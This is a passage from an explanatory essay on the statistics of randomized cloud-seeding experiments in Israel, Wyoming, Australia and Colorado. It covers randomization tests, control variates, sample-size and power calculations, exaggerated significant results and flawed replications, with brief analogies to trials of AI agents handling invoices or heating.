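Chance can also favor the treated group in a medical trial. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* (Kahan, Jairath and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial of a drug combination for patients with fluid around the lungs. The treated patients happened to start with more fluid than the placebo group (an average of 47 against 39 on the trial's scale), which gave the treatment an unfair advantage. It appeared to reduce the fluid by 12.3 points more than the placebo did. Adjusting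 for the starting amount cut the estimate to 7.6 points.

### 10,000 imaginary draws

A randomization test asks how often luck alone would produce a double ratio as high as the real one. It starts by supposing that seeding has no effect. In that case, each unit would have had the same rain whichever instruction came out of the envelope, so the analysts know exactly what they would have measured under any other draw. They proceeded as follows:

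1. They kept the measured rain and the forecast for all 206 units as they were.
2. They assigned the units to “seeded” and “unseeded” again at random, following the same block rules.
3. They calculated the double ratio for this imaginary draw.
4. They did this 10,000 times and counted how often the imaginary double ratio exceeded 1.018.

It did so in about 40% of the draws, so the p-value was 0.40. The test does not assume that rainfall follows any particular distribution, such as a bell curve, which is useful when a few storms bring so much of the rain. It also accounted for the mistakes with the envelopes by giving two units the same assignment in every imaginary draw if they had shared one in the real experiment.

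The result is a proper p-value because these imaginary draws copied a real random draw, unlike the random draws of winters in the Idaho reanalysis. The analysis also has to follow intention to treat, comparing the groups as assigned, because the test shuffles the assignments.

The analysts calculated the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated experiments by drawing units at random from the real data, with some units appearing several times and others not at all. The 95% interval ran from an 11% decrease to a 16% increase. A gain of 5% or even 10% would be compatible with the data, so Israel 4 did not prove that seeding was useless. It did count against a gain of 20%, which the team had designed the experiment to detect.

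At the early look after four years, the double ratio was slightly below 1, and the experiment continued. After the seventh winter, the committee asked whether the planned eighth could still produce a significant result. That would have required a double ratio of about 1.113 across all eight winters. Because one winter would contribute only about an eighth of the evidence, the committee estimated that the last winter alone would need a double ratio of about 2.1. Even if seeding increased rain by 25%, the probability of a ratio that high was about 0.3%, so the committee recommended stopping.

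Stopping an experiment early because the effect looks large tends to exaggerate the effect, since the experiment is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the estimate. Israel 4 stopped because the effect looked small, and Benjamini and colleagues cite an analysis of their design which found that stopping for this reason causes very little bias.

### Why a forecast beat the rain on the coast

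Earlier Israeli experiments had used rain in an unseeded area as the control variate, and the first plan for Israel 4 was to use rain on the coast, upwind of the flight lines. During the experiment, however, rain in the primary target area had a correlation of only 0.65 with rain on the coast, compared with 0.85 with the forecast. The forecast was for the locations of the gauges in the target area, so if a gauge failed on some day, the analysts could remove the matching forecast point. Using the forecast also avoided the risk of silver iodide drifting into a control area.

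Selvam, Murty and Murty, in *A New Numerical Simulation Technique for Weather Modification Experiments*, give a formula that shows how much the higher correlation is worth. For N units, half of them seeded, the variance of the double ratio is approximately

(4/N) (C_A² + C_B² − 2ρC_A C_B)

where C_A and C_B are the standard deviations of the target rain and the control variate, each divided by its mean, and ρ is the correlation between them. Without a control variate, only (4/N)C_A² remains. If the two measures are equally variable, using the control variate multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ). That is 0.70 for the coast and 0.30 for the forecast, so an experiment that relied on the coast would need more than twice as many units for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1 and the control variate gains nothing. Below that, it makes the double ratio noisier than the raw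 comparison.

Control variates rarely reduce variance this much in medicine. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 50 medical trials in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* and found that adjusting for patients' characteristics at the start reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. The adjustments did not systematically raise or lower the estimates. Simple regressions with a few characteristics chosen in advance worked at least as well as machine learning.

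*On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) examines the closest medical equivalent to adjusting for forecast rain. Researchers train a model on data from earlier patients, use it to predict how each patient in the new trial will fare, and adjust for the prediction. The owner of the invoice agent could adjust for a prediction of who will pay, as long as the prediction uses only information from before the random assignment.

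### Could the change of forecast model have biased the result?

The team changed its control variate twice. The switch from coastal rain to a forecast raises little concern, because the team found during planning that forecasts tracked rain in the target area more closely. In one subarea, the correlation with target rain was 0.81 for the forecast and 0.69 for coastal rain.

The team also later replaced its weather model, WRF, with another, COSMO, because COSMO's forecasts correlated more strongly with rain on the experiment's own unseeded days. The team then ran COSMO retroactively for every unit since the start. Kahan and colleagues warn against using a trial's own data to choose what to adjust for, because this can distort the false positive rate.

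A team could bias its result by trying several models and keeping the one that gave the double ratio it liked best. Here the team chose between two models, using a criterion that did not involve rain on seeded days. The final result was also disappointing for seeding, so it is hard to argue that the team picked a model to make seeding look good. Still, the committee reviewed the results every year and did not make the choice blind.

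The retroactive forecasts may also have contained traces of the seeding. Weather models start from observations, so if COSMO's runs used measurements made after seeding began, any extra rain could have raised the forecast too, and the double ratio would then understate the effect. Benjamini and colleagues state that the model included no effects of seeding, but they don't say which observations the retroactive runs used.

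This is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. At the experiment's precision, a significant result would have needed a double ratio of about 1.12, so the forecasts would have had to be only 6% higher on seeded units instead of 17%. The forecasts could have hidden such an effect only if they accounted for most of the extra rain. The simplest check would be to calculate the double ratio once with WRF and once with the coast. The paper doesn't report either figure, but the team has put its data and code online. Fixing the model before the first envelope was opened would have avoided the question.

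### Seeding one of two areas

In Israel 4 the planes only ever seeded for one target area. A crossover design uses two, with a buffer zone between them, and on each eligible day the draw decides which of the two to seed. Israel's first experiment, in the 1960s, alternated in this way between the north and the centre of the country. The analyst combines areas A and B in a root double ratio:

RDR = √[(A_s / A_u) × (B_s / B_u)]

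An invented example shows how this deals with a lucky draw. In it, seeding has no effect, but the days on which the draw picks A happen to be 20% wetter everywhere than the days on which it picks B. Area A then averages 12 mm when seeded and 10 mm when not, a ratio of 1.2. Area B averages 10 mm when seeded and 12 mm when not, a ratio of 0.83. The square root of the product of the two ratios is 1, which correctly indicates no effect.

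Each day also has both a seeded area and an unseeded one. According to formulas from Selvam and colleagues, the root double ratio has a quarter of the variance, and so half the standard error, of an ordinary double ratio from the same number of days.

The design needs two areas that are both suitable for seeding, close enough for their rain to be well correlated but far enough apart that silver iodide doesn't drift from one to the other. The combined result for the two areas can hide effects in opposite directions. Gabriel and Rosenfeld (1990) found, in *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment*, an apparent increase in the north and an equally strong apparent decrease in the south. They could not tell whether seeding had really had opposite effects or whether one or both were due to chance. Heavier natural rain on the days when the north was seeded would produce the same pattern.

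An AI agent that controls heating could be tested in a similar way, by randomly choosing which of two similar office blocks it runs. Because buildings hold their warmth overnight, the agent's settings on one day could affect the next day's gas bill, so each random choice would probably have to cover a week or more.

Even a crossover can be too weak to detect a small effect. The Wyoming project with the inconclusive 3% increase was a six-year crossover between two mountain ranges, with extra snow gauges to account for natural variation. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) reports a p-value of 0.28 for that increase.

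## How many trials does a small effect need?

With 118 cases, researchers can't distinguish a 3% increase like the one in Wyoming from luck. Planners can estimate in advance how many cases a trial needs if they know roughly how much results vary from case to case and how small an effect they want to detect.

### Working out the number

Israel 4 provides a realistic noise level. In simulations, Benjamini and colleagues found that the logarithm of the double ratio follows a bell curve very closely. The curve is centred on ln(1 + effect), where an effect of 0.2 means 20% more rain. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, shrinks with the square root of the number of units, *n*:

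SE = s / √n

Here *s* is the noise from a single unit. In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, a result is significant if the logarithm is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the true effect were exactly at that threshold, half of all trials would miss it. Planners usually want statistical power of 80%, meaning that four trials in five would detect the effect. The centre of the curve then has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, so

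ln(1 + effect) = (1.645 + 0.842) × s / √n

Solving for *n* gives

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / ln(1 + effect))²

Israel 4 had a standard error of 0.07 with 206 units, so *s* is 0.07 × √206, or about 1.0. The experiment averaged 29 units a year. The table applies the formula to those two numbers. Benjamini and colleagues did not publish the table's results.

| True increase in rain | Units needed | Years at 29 units a year |
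|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 6 |
| 10% | 690 | 23 |
| 5% | 2,600 | 89 |
| 1% | 63,000 | over 2,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of units needed. The last row matters because seeding operators commonly argue that even a 1% increase would be worth the cost (Geerts and Rauber, 2022, *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation*). If the operators are right, seeding could be worth buying even though no affordable trial of this kind could show that it works.

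Israel 4's planners had only rainfall from earlier years to work from, and they expected to need about 300 units to detect a 20% increase, which implies an *s* of about 1.3. The experiment was less noisy than that, but it produced fewer units than the 35 to 40 a year they expected, partly because a fault grounded the plane for a month. The two errors roughly cancelled out, and with 206 units the experiment had about an 83% chance of detecting a 20% increase.

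A better control variate reduces the number of units needed. If an analyst uses regression to predict each unit's rain from the control variate, roughly 1 − r² of the variance remains, where *r* is the correlation between the two. By this measure too, an experiment using Israel 4's forecast (r = 0.85) needs about half as many units as one using rain on the coast (r = 0.65). But even with a forecast whose correlation is 0.95, detecting a 5% effect would take about 920 units, or 31 years.

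### Why significant results are too large

With a standard error of 0.07, only an estimated increase above about 12% is significant. If seeding really adds 5%, a trial like Israel 4 will reach that threshold about 17% of the time, and its estimate will then be at least 2.4 times the true effect.

| True increase | Chance of a significant result | Average estimate among significant results |
|---|---|---|
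| None | 5% | 16% |
| 5% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 39% | 18% |
| 20% | 83% | 23% |

The significant estimates average 16% to 18% whether the true increase is zero, 5% or 10%. Someone who sees only the significant trials therefore can't tell these cases apart from the size of their estimates.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a Type M (magnitude) error, and they call the factor by which the estimate is too large the exaggeration ratio. They recommend calculating this ratio both before and after a study. People who run experiments on websites call the same problem the winner's curse, a term varunprajan quotes from the experimenter Ron Kohavi in *A graphical exploration of power, type S, and type M errors*.

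Some statisticians and methodologists doubt that the calculation is useful after a study. Error Statistics' *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) accepts that an estimate can exceed a value already known on good evidence to be correct, but denies that this is reasoning about power. Nobody has such a value for cloud seeding. The factor of 2.4 applies only if the true increase is 5%. If the true increase is 15%, an estimate of 15% is accurate. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has said these calculations have mainly rhetorical value and are not a method he would use in practice. They are still useful for planning, because a team that considers 5% plausible can work out before the first flight that any significant result will probably be far too large.

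Small studies can mislead in this way even when no one runs a significance test. Researchers at the University of Wyoming flew instruments over one of the state's seeded ranges and estimated an increase of up to 25%, based on seven light storms. They then got funding for two more years of flights. Those flights did not reproduce an effect that large, although radar echoes were still stronger overall in the seeded clouds. This account comes from *Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program* (Busto and Kowalski, 2015), a memo to Colorado's water board that includes the Wyoming project's draft executive summary.

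### Wyoming: half the cases it needed

The Wyoming project cost $14 million over nine years. One contractor did the seeding and another, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, evaluated it. The crossover experiment ran from 2008 to 2014. In each case, a random draw decided whether ground generators would seed the Medicine Bow range or the Sierra Madre for the next four hours. A case could begin only if the air near the mountain tops was colder than −8 °C, the wind would carry the silver iodide into the clouds, and instruments detected supercooled water. Each measuring site had three snow gauges so that the team could spot a faulty one.

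*Evaluating winter orographic cloud seeding* (2014), which describes the design, estimates that the project needed 110 cases to detect a 15% change and 236 to detect a 10% change. Both figures fit the formula above if *s* is about 0.59, well below Israel 4's 1.0. The crossover design is probably one reason for the lower value. A trial with an *s* of 0.59 needs only about a third as many units as one with an *s* of 1.0.

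The team had expected 65 to 70 cases a winter, but suitable weather was much rarer. SweetwaterNOW's *UW Scientists Contribute to Cloud Seeding Research* reports 25 to 30 cases in a typical season. Wyoming's legislature twice paid for two more years because there were too few cases. Of the final 154 cases, the analysts excluded 23 because of problems with the gauge data and 13 because too few generators were available. The remaining 118 were enough to detect a 15% increase, but detecting a 10% increase required twice as many.

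With the planners' noise level, the 3% result has a rough 95% interval from 7% less snow to 15% more. If the true increase was 5%, the project would have needed about 900 cases to detect it, or 45 years at about 20 usable cases a winter. Geerts and Rauber likewise conclude that detecting an effect as small as the one in Wyoming would have required more than 1,000 cases.

The project team then looked for reasons the estimate was so low. Computer simulations indicated that in 18 cases, silver iodide released over the Sierra Madre had also increased snow on the Medicine Bow range, which was supposed to be unseeded. Without those cases, the estimate rose to 9%. Among the 62 cases with the most hours of generator operation, it was 17%. Both explanations are physically reasonable, but the team chose these subsets after the main result. In its summary, the team concedes that it can't call these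 estimates statistically significant, yet it relies partly on them to conclude that seeding adds 5% to 15% in suitable storms with enough silver iodide. The 17% is especially weak evidence because, with only 62 cases, an estimate would have to exceed about 13% to reach significance even in a test planned in advance.

*Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* later compared weather simulations with and without seeding and found a smaller average increase of 5%, with the middle half of the simulations between 3% and 7%. Only about 30% of the year's precipitation came from clouds that met the seeding criteria, so a 5% increase in those storms would add about 1.5% to the annual total. The 5% estimate is more precise than the one from the gauges, but it depends on the model simulating seeded clouds correctly.

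### The Snowy Mountains: a trial with known odds

The power company Snowy Hydro ran a similar trial in south-eastern Australia from 2005 to 2009. *Evaluation Plan for a Snow Enhancement Experiment in Australia* (Manton, Dai and Warren, 2009) describes how its planners used simulation to estimate their chance of detecting an effect. They took 214 past five-hour periods that would have qualified for seeding and drew 99 at random, with repeats allowed. They labelled 66 of these “seeded”, because the trial would seed two periods for each one it left unseeded, and multiplied the target area's precipitation in those 66 by a chosen factor. Then they checked whether their statistical test detected the increase. They repeated this process 600 times for each effect size.

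| Increase added to the data | Found at the 5% level | Found at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% of simulations | 27% |
| 10% | 28% | 42% |
| 20% | 63% | 77% |
| 40% | 98% | 99% |

These results are for a regression on precipitation in a control area. The double ratio did worse, detecting a 20% increase at the 5% significance level in only 53% of simulations.

Because the odds were poor, the planners relaxed the significance threshold for precipitation to 10%. To compensate, they required chemical tests to show more silver in the snow from seeded units, at the 5% level. But silver can reach the ground without adding snow. If it does reliably, the chemical test will succeed whether or not seeding increases snowfall, and the chance of a false positive for precipitation will stay close to 10%.

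The trial produced 107 units. The silver test succeeded overwhelmingly, but the precipitation test failed. Snowy Hydro's *Snowy Precipitation Enhancement Research Project 2009 Annual Report* (2009) gives an increase of 7% with a p-value of 0.24, while the Wyoming summary puts the Australian result at 4%. As in Wyoming, the analysts then dropped the units in which the generators had run for relatively few hours. *A Confirmatory Snowfall Enhancement Project in the Snowy Mountains of Australia* (2011) reports that this raised the increase to 14%, with a p-value of 0.08 in the primary target area and 0.03 in a larger area. Finding the same pattern in two trials on different continents makes it more credible that too little silver iodide weakens the effect, although neither trial had set the cut-off in advance.

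Manton, Peace and colleagues (2017), in *Further analysis of a snowfall enhancement project in the Snowy Mountains*, later found significant increases using all the units, after a systematic search for better ways to predict natural precipitation led them to add a measure of how air flows over the mountains. With the new method, results from a second phase, from 2010 to 2013, were consistent with those from the first. That is encouraging, but it is a weaker finding than a second significant increase in a test fixed beforehand.

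In May 2008, before the result was known, the New South Wales government extended the trial to 2015 and more than doubled the target area.

### What a failed test leaves open

Snowy Hydro's report wrongly describes the p-value of 0.24 as a 24% probability that the outcome could have been due to chance, and the Wyoming summary makes the same mistake with its 28%. This interpretation would falsely imply a 76% chance that seeding had worked in Australia.

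The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as evidence that seeding has no effect. Trials have less power to detect small effects, so the same result can be good evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one. Suppose someone thinks seeding is equally likely to add 5% or nothing, and then learns only that a trial like Israel 4 found no significant increase. The probability of a 5% effect should fall from 50% to about 47%, because the trial would probably have missed it anyway. If the two possibilities were instead a 20% effect and no effect, the probability of the 20% effect should fall from 50% to about 15%.

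This also makes it misleading to count successes and failures. Benjamini and colleagues note that most seeding experiments have failed to demonstrate a benefit, but if seeding always added 5%, about five out of six trials like theirs would still fail to demonstrate a benefit. Combining the estimates is more informative. Israel 4, Wyoming and the first Snowy Mountains trial all found small increases, and weighting them by their precision gives an average of about 3%, with a 95% interval from roughly a 4% decrease to an 11% increase. The calculation is crude because the climates and seeding methods differed, but it suggests that any average effect is probably modest, without settling whether there is one.

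Geerts and Rauber conclude that most randomized seeding experiments are too slow and expensive to be practical, and recommend studying the physical processes inside seeded clouds instead.

### When an AI agent's trials are cheap enough

Trials of AI agents can often avoid this limit because units are plentiful. Suppose 60% of customers pay an invoice within the month without a reminder, and the agent raises that to 63%, a relative increase of 5%. Detecting that increase takes about 6,500 invoices, half of them assigned to the agent, according to the version of the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. A company that sends 10,000 invoices a month could enrol enough in three weeks and have its answer a month later. A small firm that sends 100 a month would need more than five years. Developers who test agents on simulated tasks are in the best position because they can run thousands of tasks and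 pay only for the computing.

However, the sample size is the number of independent units, which can be much smaller than the number of actions. If the 6,500 invoices all go to 40 large customers, each with its own payment habits, the trial provides far less information than 6,500 independent invoices would. An agent that heats an office block may adjust the valves every minute, but a trial that can switch control only once a week gets 52 units a year. Suppose the weekly gas bill still varies by 10% after the analyst accounts for outdoor temperature. Detecting a 5% saving would take about 94 weeks, though testing in many buildings at once would be quicker.

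Rare outcomes require large trials, even when each task costs little. If a serious failure happens once in 10,000 tasks and a new agent halves that rate, a trial needs about 740,000 tasks to detect the improvement. A software company might handle that many in a week, but a hospital could take decades.

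## Why did the Colorado results not hold?

Precipitation increases of 5% or 10% are hard to detect in a trial, but two randomized experiments at Climax, Colorado, reported much larger ones. Seeding seemed to increase snowfall from warmer storms by at least 50%. The second experiment's results were consistent with the first's, and the US government planned an expensive follow-up project based on them. But by 1979, the experimenters themselves doubted the results.

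### Two experiments with the same answer

Lewis Grant of Colorado State University led a team that burned silver iodide in ground generators upwind of a target area near the Climax mine. *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* (Braham, 1979) describes the design. Each experimental unit was a 24-hour period for which independent forecasters expected at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at Leadville, 15 miles from the target. A random draw determined which units were seeded, with half seeded in each block of 20 to 40.

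Climax I ran from 1960 to 1965. Seeded days had more snow overall, but the statistical support was weak. When the team then sorted the days by weather, the gains seemed to come mainly from days with upslope winds and a temperature above about −23 °C at the 500-millibar level, roughly 5.5 km above sea level. Below about −27 °C, seeding seemed to reduce snowfall.

The team had a physical explanation for this, which assumed that cloud tops were near the 500-millibar level. Clouds with very cold tops make plenty of ice naturally, so extra crystals only compete for the same water, while clouds with warmer tops might have spare water and too little ice.

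Grant knew the risk of choosing categories after seeing the data, and repeated the experiment for another five years. With minor exceptions, Climax II confirmed the first result, and its statistical significance was stronger. According to *Cloud Seeding History* by the meteorologist Art Rangno, who later became a leading critic of these experiments, the team reported gains of 50% to 100% in Climax I, and up to 200% in the warm category. A third experiment by the same university, at Wolf Creek Pass in southwestern Colorado, ended in 1970 with similar results.

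If a treatment does nothing, two independent trials will both give a significant result at the 0.05 level only once in 400 attempts, which helps explain why people were convinced. In 1973 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded from Climax that “precipitation can be substantially increased and on a determinate basis”.

### The Pilot Project

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that supplies water to much of the American West, had already acted on the first results. In June 1968 it funded the university's scientists and their consultants to design the Colorado River Basin Pilot Project, which ran from 1970 to 1975 in the San Juan Mountains. The target area covered about 3,100 square kilometres and had up to 87 recording gauges. The contractor who measured the snow did not know which days were seeded. A separate million-dollar grant paid for research into the ecological effects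 of the extra snow and the silver iodide.

In its planning, the Bureau assumed that seeding would produce 55% more precipitation on suitable days, enough to add about a third to a winter's total. An effect that large should have been easy to find. The formula for Israel 4 implies that even an experiment with twice as much noise as Israel 4 would need only about 130 days for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the Pilot Project had 119 days after four winters.

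In *Project Skywater*, a progress report from the Bureau of Reclamation's own research branch, Silverman acknowledged that the first four winters of the Colorado experiment showed no difference beyond chance between seeded and unseeded days on the criteria fixed beforehand. Aerometric Research's *Executive Summary of Comprehensive Evaluation* (1976), which covers all five winters, also found no overall difference.

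Aerometric Research, which evaluated the project, gave several explanations. Many of the seeded clouds were of the wrong type, and on some days the forecast storm hardly appeared. Silver iodide from one seeded day could also drift back over the mountains on the next experimental day. The *Executive Summary of Comprehensive Evaluation* puts this contamination at 7.6% of the three-hour blocks, which is too little to explain the result. If seeding added 55% and also affected 7.6% of the unseeded snowfall, the comparison would still show a gain of about 49%.

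The missed forecasts are a better explanation. If half the snow on seeded days fell from unsuitable clouds, a 55% effect on the rest would average about 27% overall. A trial with twice Israel 4's noise would need more than 400 days to detect an effect of that size. So the Pilot Project did not rule out a large effect in suitable clouds. But a water agency can seed only on the days its forecasters pick, and there was no evidence of extra snow on those days.

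When the evaluators removed the missed forecasts and divided the remaining days into six-hour blocks, they found significant increases in precipitation from some kinds of cloud. They estimated that seeding could add about 10% to the precipitation of an average winter, and said their findings agreed with Climax. Braham also considered the Climax hypotheses verified.

Paul Mielke, the Climax experiments' statistician, disagreed. In a comment on *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, he pointed out that a real replication would have used 24-hour units and the same temperature categories as Climax (Mielke 1979). The Pilot Project's later analysis used shorter time blocks and much better measurements of the air above the mountains. Those measurements showed that the temperature at 500 millibars was a poor guide to the temperature at the cloud top, which undermined the explanation for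 the Climax results.

In 1968 the Climax team reported that clouds with tops warmer than −20 °C had too few natural ice-forming particles to produce snow. Rangno recounts that research flights by aircraft from two universities late in the project found far more ice crystals in such clouds than the team had reported, so there was little need to seed most of them.

### Heavier snow across western Colorado

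The Climax team discovered the worst problem while planning research into whether seeding could affect precipitation far outside a target area. To prepare, they compared precipitation on seeded and unseeded Climax days at every hourly weather station in Colorado, then mapped the ratios over the western half of the state.

If seeding had caused the gains, the high ratios should have been concentrated around Climax. In the warm category, they appeared across the whole region. Mielke concluded that at least part of the reported increases came from chance natural differences between the seeded and unseeded days.

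Natural differences in precipitation between seeded and unseeded days can account for most of an apparent gain, as in Israel 4. If distant stations also had 40% more snow on the seeded days, a 50% gain at the target would shrink to about 7%.

Vardiman and Moore (1978) had already reported a likely reason suggested by Grant. The seeded days seemed to include more warm, moist storms from the southwest than the unseeded days. The balanced blocks did not prevent this imbalance, and a small category that the team had defined afterward was especially vulnerable to it.

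Rangno found the same flaw at Wolf Creek Pass, where the random draw had assigned whole winters. Assigning whole winters made a lucky draw more likely. In an experiment with six winters, three of them seeded, there are only 20 possible draws, and one of them puts the three snowiest winters in the seeded group.

A regional pattern could also mean that the seeding affected the whole region. The Pilot Project's evaluators argued this about their own data, where they thought seeding had affected places up to 160 km from the generators, including some well west of the target, where they had not expected an effect. For Climax, Mielke preferred the natural explanation, even though his colleagues had been hoping to study distant effects. Grant's storm counts support him, because silver iodide can't change how many southwesterly storms arrive on seeded days.

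Correcting for luck in which days were seeded was difficult. Few comparison stations were at the same altitude as the Climax gauges, and silver iodide could have reached even those. Sorting the days into finer weather types could make the comparison fairer, but it left so few days of each type that the team had to pool the two experiments and could no longer check whether the second confirmed the first.

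### A second error in a pooled study

By this time, the Climax data had already influenced other research. Vardiman and Moore had combined 1,248 cases from seven seeding projects, including 420 from Climax, to work out which clouds to seed. They asked readers to reserve full judgement but argued that the pattern was too strong for the Climax problem to matter much unless it was very severe.

Seventeen months later, *Reanalysis of “Generalized Criteria for Seeding Winter Orographic Clouds”* (1980) corrected the study for a different reason. It found that the study had included periods at Climax that were never part of the randomized experiment and had counted most of them as unseeded.

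| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | 499 | 479 |
| Unseeded cases | 749 | 524 |
| Average precipitation, seeded (mm in 6 hours) | 2.84 | 2.87 |
| Average precipitation, unseeded (mm in 6 hours) | 2.12 | 2.57 |
| Seeded ÷ unseeded | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.066 |

The seeded average hardly changed, but the unseeded average rose by a fifth. The figures imply that the 225 or so unseeded cases that were dropped had averaged only about 1.1 mm. A low average is expected for these cases, because any period with a reasonable cloud could enter the study, while the real experimental days required a forecast of snow. The original study had therefore compared days chosen by forecasters with a group that included many days they had not chosen.

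For clouds with top temperatures between −10 and −30 °C, the corrected data still showed a 31% gain, with a p-value of 0.002. But that temperature range came from a search of the data, and the correction did not account for the lucky draw at Climax.

### What each side conceded

Rangno was the Pilot Project's forecaster for all five winters, so his account is well informed but partisan. He writes that the experimenters began to recheck their work after a Durango newspaper reported in November 1975 that a project meteorologist would reanalyse it. By 1977, he says, they accepted that the random draw had favoured seeding in both Climax experiments, and at a conference in Banff in October 1979 they retracted the results verbally.

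The published record supports the first part of this account better than the second. Vardiman and Moore wrote that “some fraction” of the effect might be due to the imbalance, and Mielke wrote “at least part”. These are serious concessions but not full retractions. Mielke, Grant and colleagues also did not abandon the experiments. They published a statistical reanalysis in 1981 and defended it against critics in 1983. Rangno regards this later work as an attempt to recover a success that had been lost.

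In *A reevaluation of the Climax cloud seeding experiments using NOAA published data* (1987), Rangno and the cloud physicist Peter Hobbs then checked the underlying data. By Rangno's account, they found numerous errors in the Climax II records, mostly in favour of seeded days in the warm category. After they corrected the errors, Climax II no longer showed either a successful seeding effect or a lucky draw of seeded days.

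Mielke blamed natural differences between the days for what went wrong in Climax II, while Rangno now blames mistakes in assigning storms to days. The regional map can't easily show which explanation is right, because wrongly listing a snowy day as a warm seeded day would raise the seeded average at every station in the region, just as it would rise if the seeded days happened to be naturally snowier. Either explanation removes support for a large effect of seeding.

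Rangno and Hobbs added several criticisms in a later paper, *Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments* (1993). They reported that the experimenters had carried out the randomization incorrectly, which distorted the picture of natural snowfall on unseeded days. They also calculated that silver iodide from the ground generators was unlikely to have affected snowfall at Climax when the wind was from the southwest, yet the largest reported effect was in those conditions. Grant's group had earlier found evidence that seeding material reached the area in some kinds of weather, but that answers the objection only if the material also reached the clouds in southwesterly storms.

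In 1995, Mielke also said he felt that analysing whole 24-hour units had held back better analyses, since the weather is more uniform over three hours. He had once thought the 24-hour units important because the team had randomized whole days. Rangno accepts that the experimenters sincerely believed in their results, and admits that he stayed silent for most of the Pilot Project about problems he knew of. He says the sceptical view had prevailed, with rare exceptions, by 1995.

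### Why the second experiment gave false confidence

Searching through weather categories can explain the success of Climax I but not that of Climax II, because the team already knew which category to test in the second experiment. The search still makes the pair of results less impressive. If it made success in at least one category of Climax I very likely, the chance of both experiments succeeding by luck is closer to 1 in 20 than to 1 in 400. A lucky result in Climax II would then be unusual but not astonishing, especially since researchers ran many seeding experiments in those decades.

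The choice of control stations had a similar effect. The team selected them halfway through Climax I, when they could already see some of the results. Rangno and Hobbs found no effect of seeding in the part of the experiment that came after this choice. If the choice created a false gain of 40% in the first half and there was no gain in the second, the experiment as a whole would still show a gain of about 20%. The Idaho evaluators had also chosen their stations after seeing an early result.

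It was reasonable for Climax II to use the same stations again, because by then they were fixed in advance. The greater danger was that the same group ran both experiments and prepared both sets of data, knowing which days ought to show a gain. If Rangno is right about the errors, this is how a false result got through a second randomized test. A fair draw does not protect a result from mistakes that someone makes later, when assigning snowfall and temperatures to days. Rangno also believes the team was under great pressure to succeed again, because the Bureau awarded the $468,000 design contract when Climax II still had two years to run.

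Much of the supporting evidence was not independent either, because the team calculated it from the same days as the main result. In all three Colorado experiments, snow on the warm seeded days fell for longer, but not more heavily, which seemed to fit a small, steady supply of silver iodide. On unseeded days, snowfall dropped as the air at 500 millibars got warmer, which seemed to show that warm clouds could benefit from seeding. But both patterns could appear without any effect of seeding if the seeded days happened to have longer storms or if the records were wrong.

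A company that tests its invoice agent twice could make the same mistake. Suppose its software wrongly drops some unpaid invoices that the agent handled. A second trial with new customers and a new random draw would repeat the false gain, because the same software would process the results. An outside team that worked from the original bank records would be much more likely to find the error, as Rangno and Hobbs did when they went back to the government's published weather data.

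## Why did Israel seed clouds for 38 years and then stop?

The Climax results lost much of their support within about a decade. Two Israeli experiments from the same period stayed credible for longer, and because of their results Israel seeded clouds over its north from 1975 to 2013. The Israel 4 trial then estimated a rainfall gain of only 1.8%, and the Water Authority ended the seeding. It is still unclear whether those 38 winters of seeding produced any extra rain.

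### Three earlier experiments

Benjamini and colleagues summarise the experiments that came before theirs.

| Experiment | When | Where | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel 1 | 1961–67, 364 days | North or centre, chosen at random each day | 15% more rain (p = 0.009) |
| Israel 2 | 1969–75, 388 days | North or south, chosen at random | 13% more rain in the north (p = 0.028) |
| Israel 3 | 1975–95 | South only | No benefit |

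The largest gain in Israel 1, 22%, was in a northern strip that ended about 10 km short of Lake Kinneret. For Israel 2, the researchers moved the northern flight line inland and extended the target area over the lake's drainage basin. They also had a physical explanation from early measurements, suggesting that Israeli clouds had plenty of small droplets but too little ice, which silver iodide could supply.

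A second significant result from a separate randomized experiment looked like confirmation, and regular seeding of the north began in November 1975.

### The other half of Israel 2

The 13% came from only one of Israel 2's two targets. Analysts compared the northern target with the coast just upwind of it and left out the southern target, which some papers call the centre. The comparison was legitimate because the researchers had modified the crossover design so that they could evaluate the north separately (Rosenfeld and Farbstein, 1992, *Possible influence of desert dust on seedability of clouds in Israel*). But readers couldn't tell how seeding had turned out in the south.

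Gabriel and Rosenfeld published the southern results in 1990, 15 years after the experiment ended. The double ratio there was 0.85, an apparent loss of 15%. Combining the two areas, as in an ordinary crossover, gives

√(1.13 × 0.85) = 0.98

which means no overall gain. Both sides of the later dispute agree that the researchers designed Israel 2 to confirm Israel 1. By that standard it had failed, and Israel had already been seeding for 15 years.

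Real but opposite effects could also cancel out like this, but anyone who accepts the northern gain has to explain the southern loss.

### Heavy rain across the border

Rangno and Hobbs, who had reanalysed Climax, argued in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* (1995) that luck explained the results of both experiments. They compared rain on seeded and unseeded days across the whole region. In Israel 2, the days when planes seeded the north had heavier rain in Lebanon, Jordan and most of Israel, a much larger area than the planes could plausibly have affected. If the random draw had happened to assign wetter days to the north, that would explain both the northern gain and the southern loss.

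The comparison with the coast should have removed this natural difference. Rangno and Hobbs replied that the coastal control stations lay in a small area where the difference between seeded and unseeded days was unusually low for the region. The experimenters had selected those stations after the experiment began, and comparisons with almost no other stations showed a significant gain in the north.

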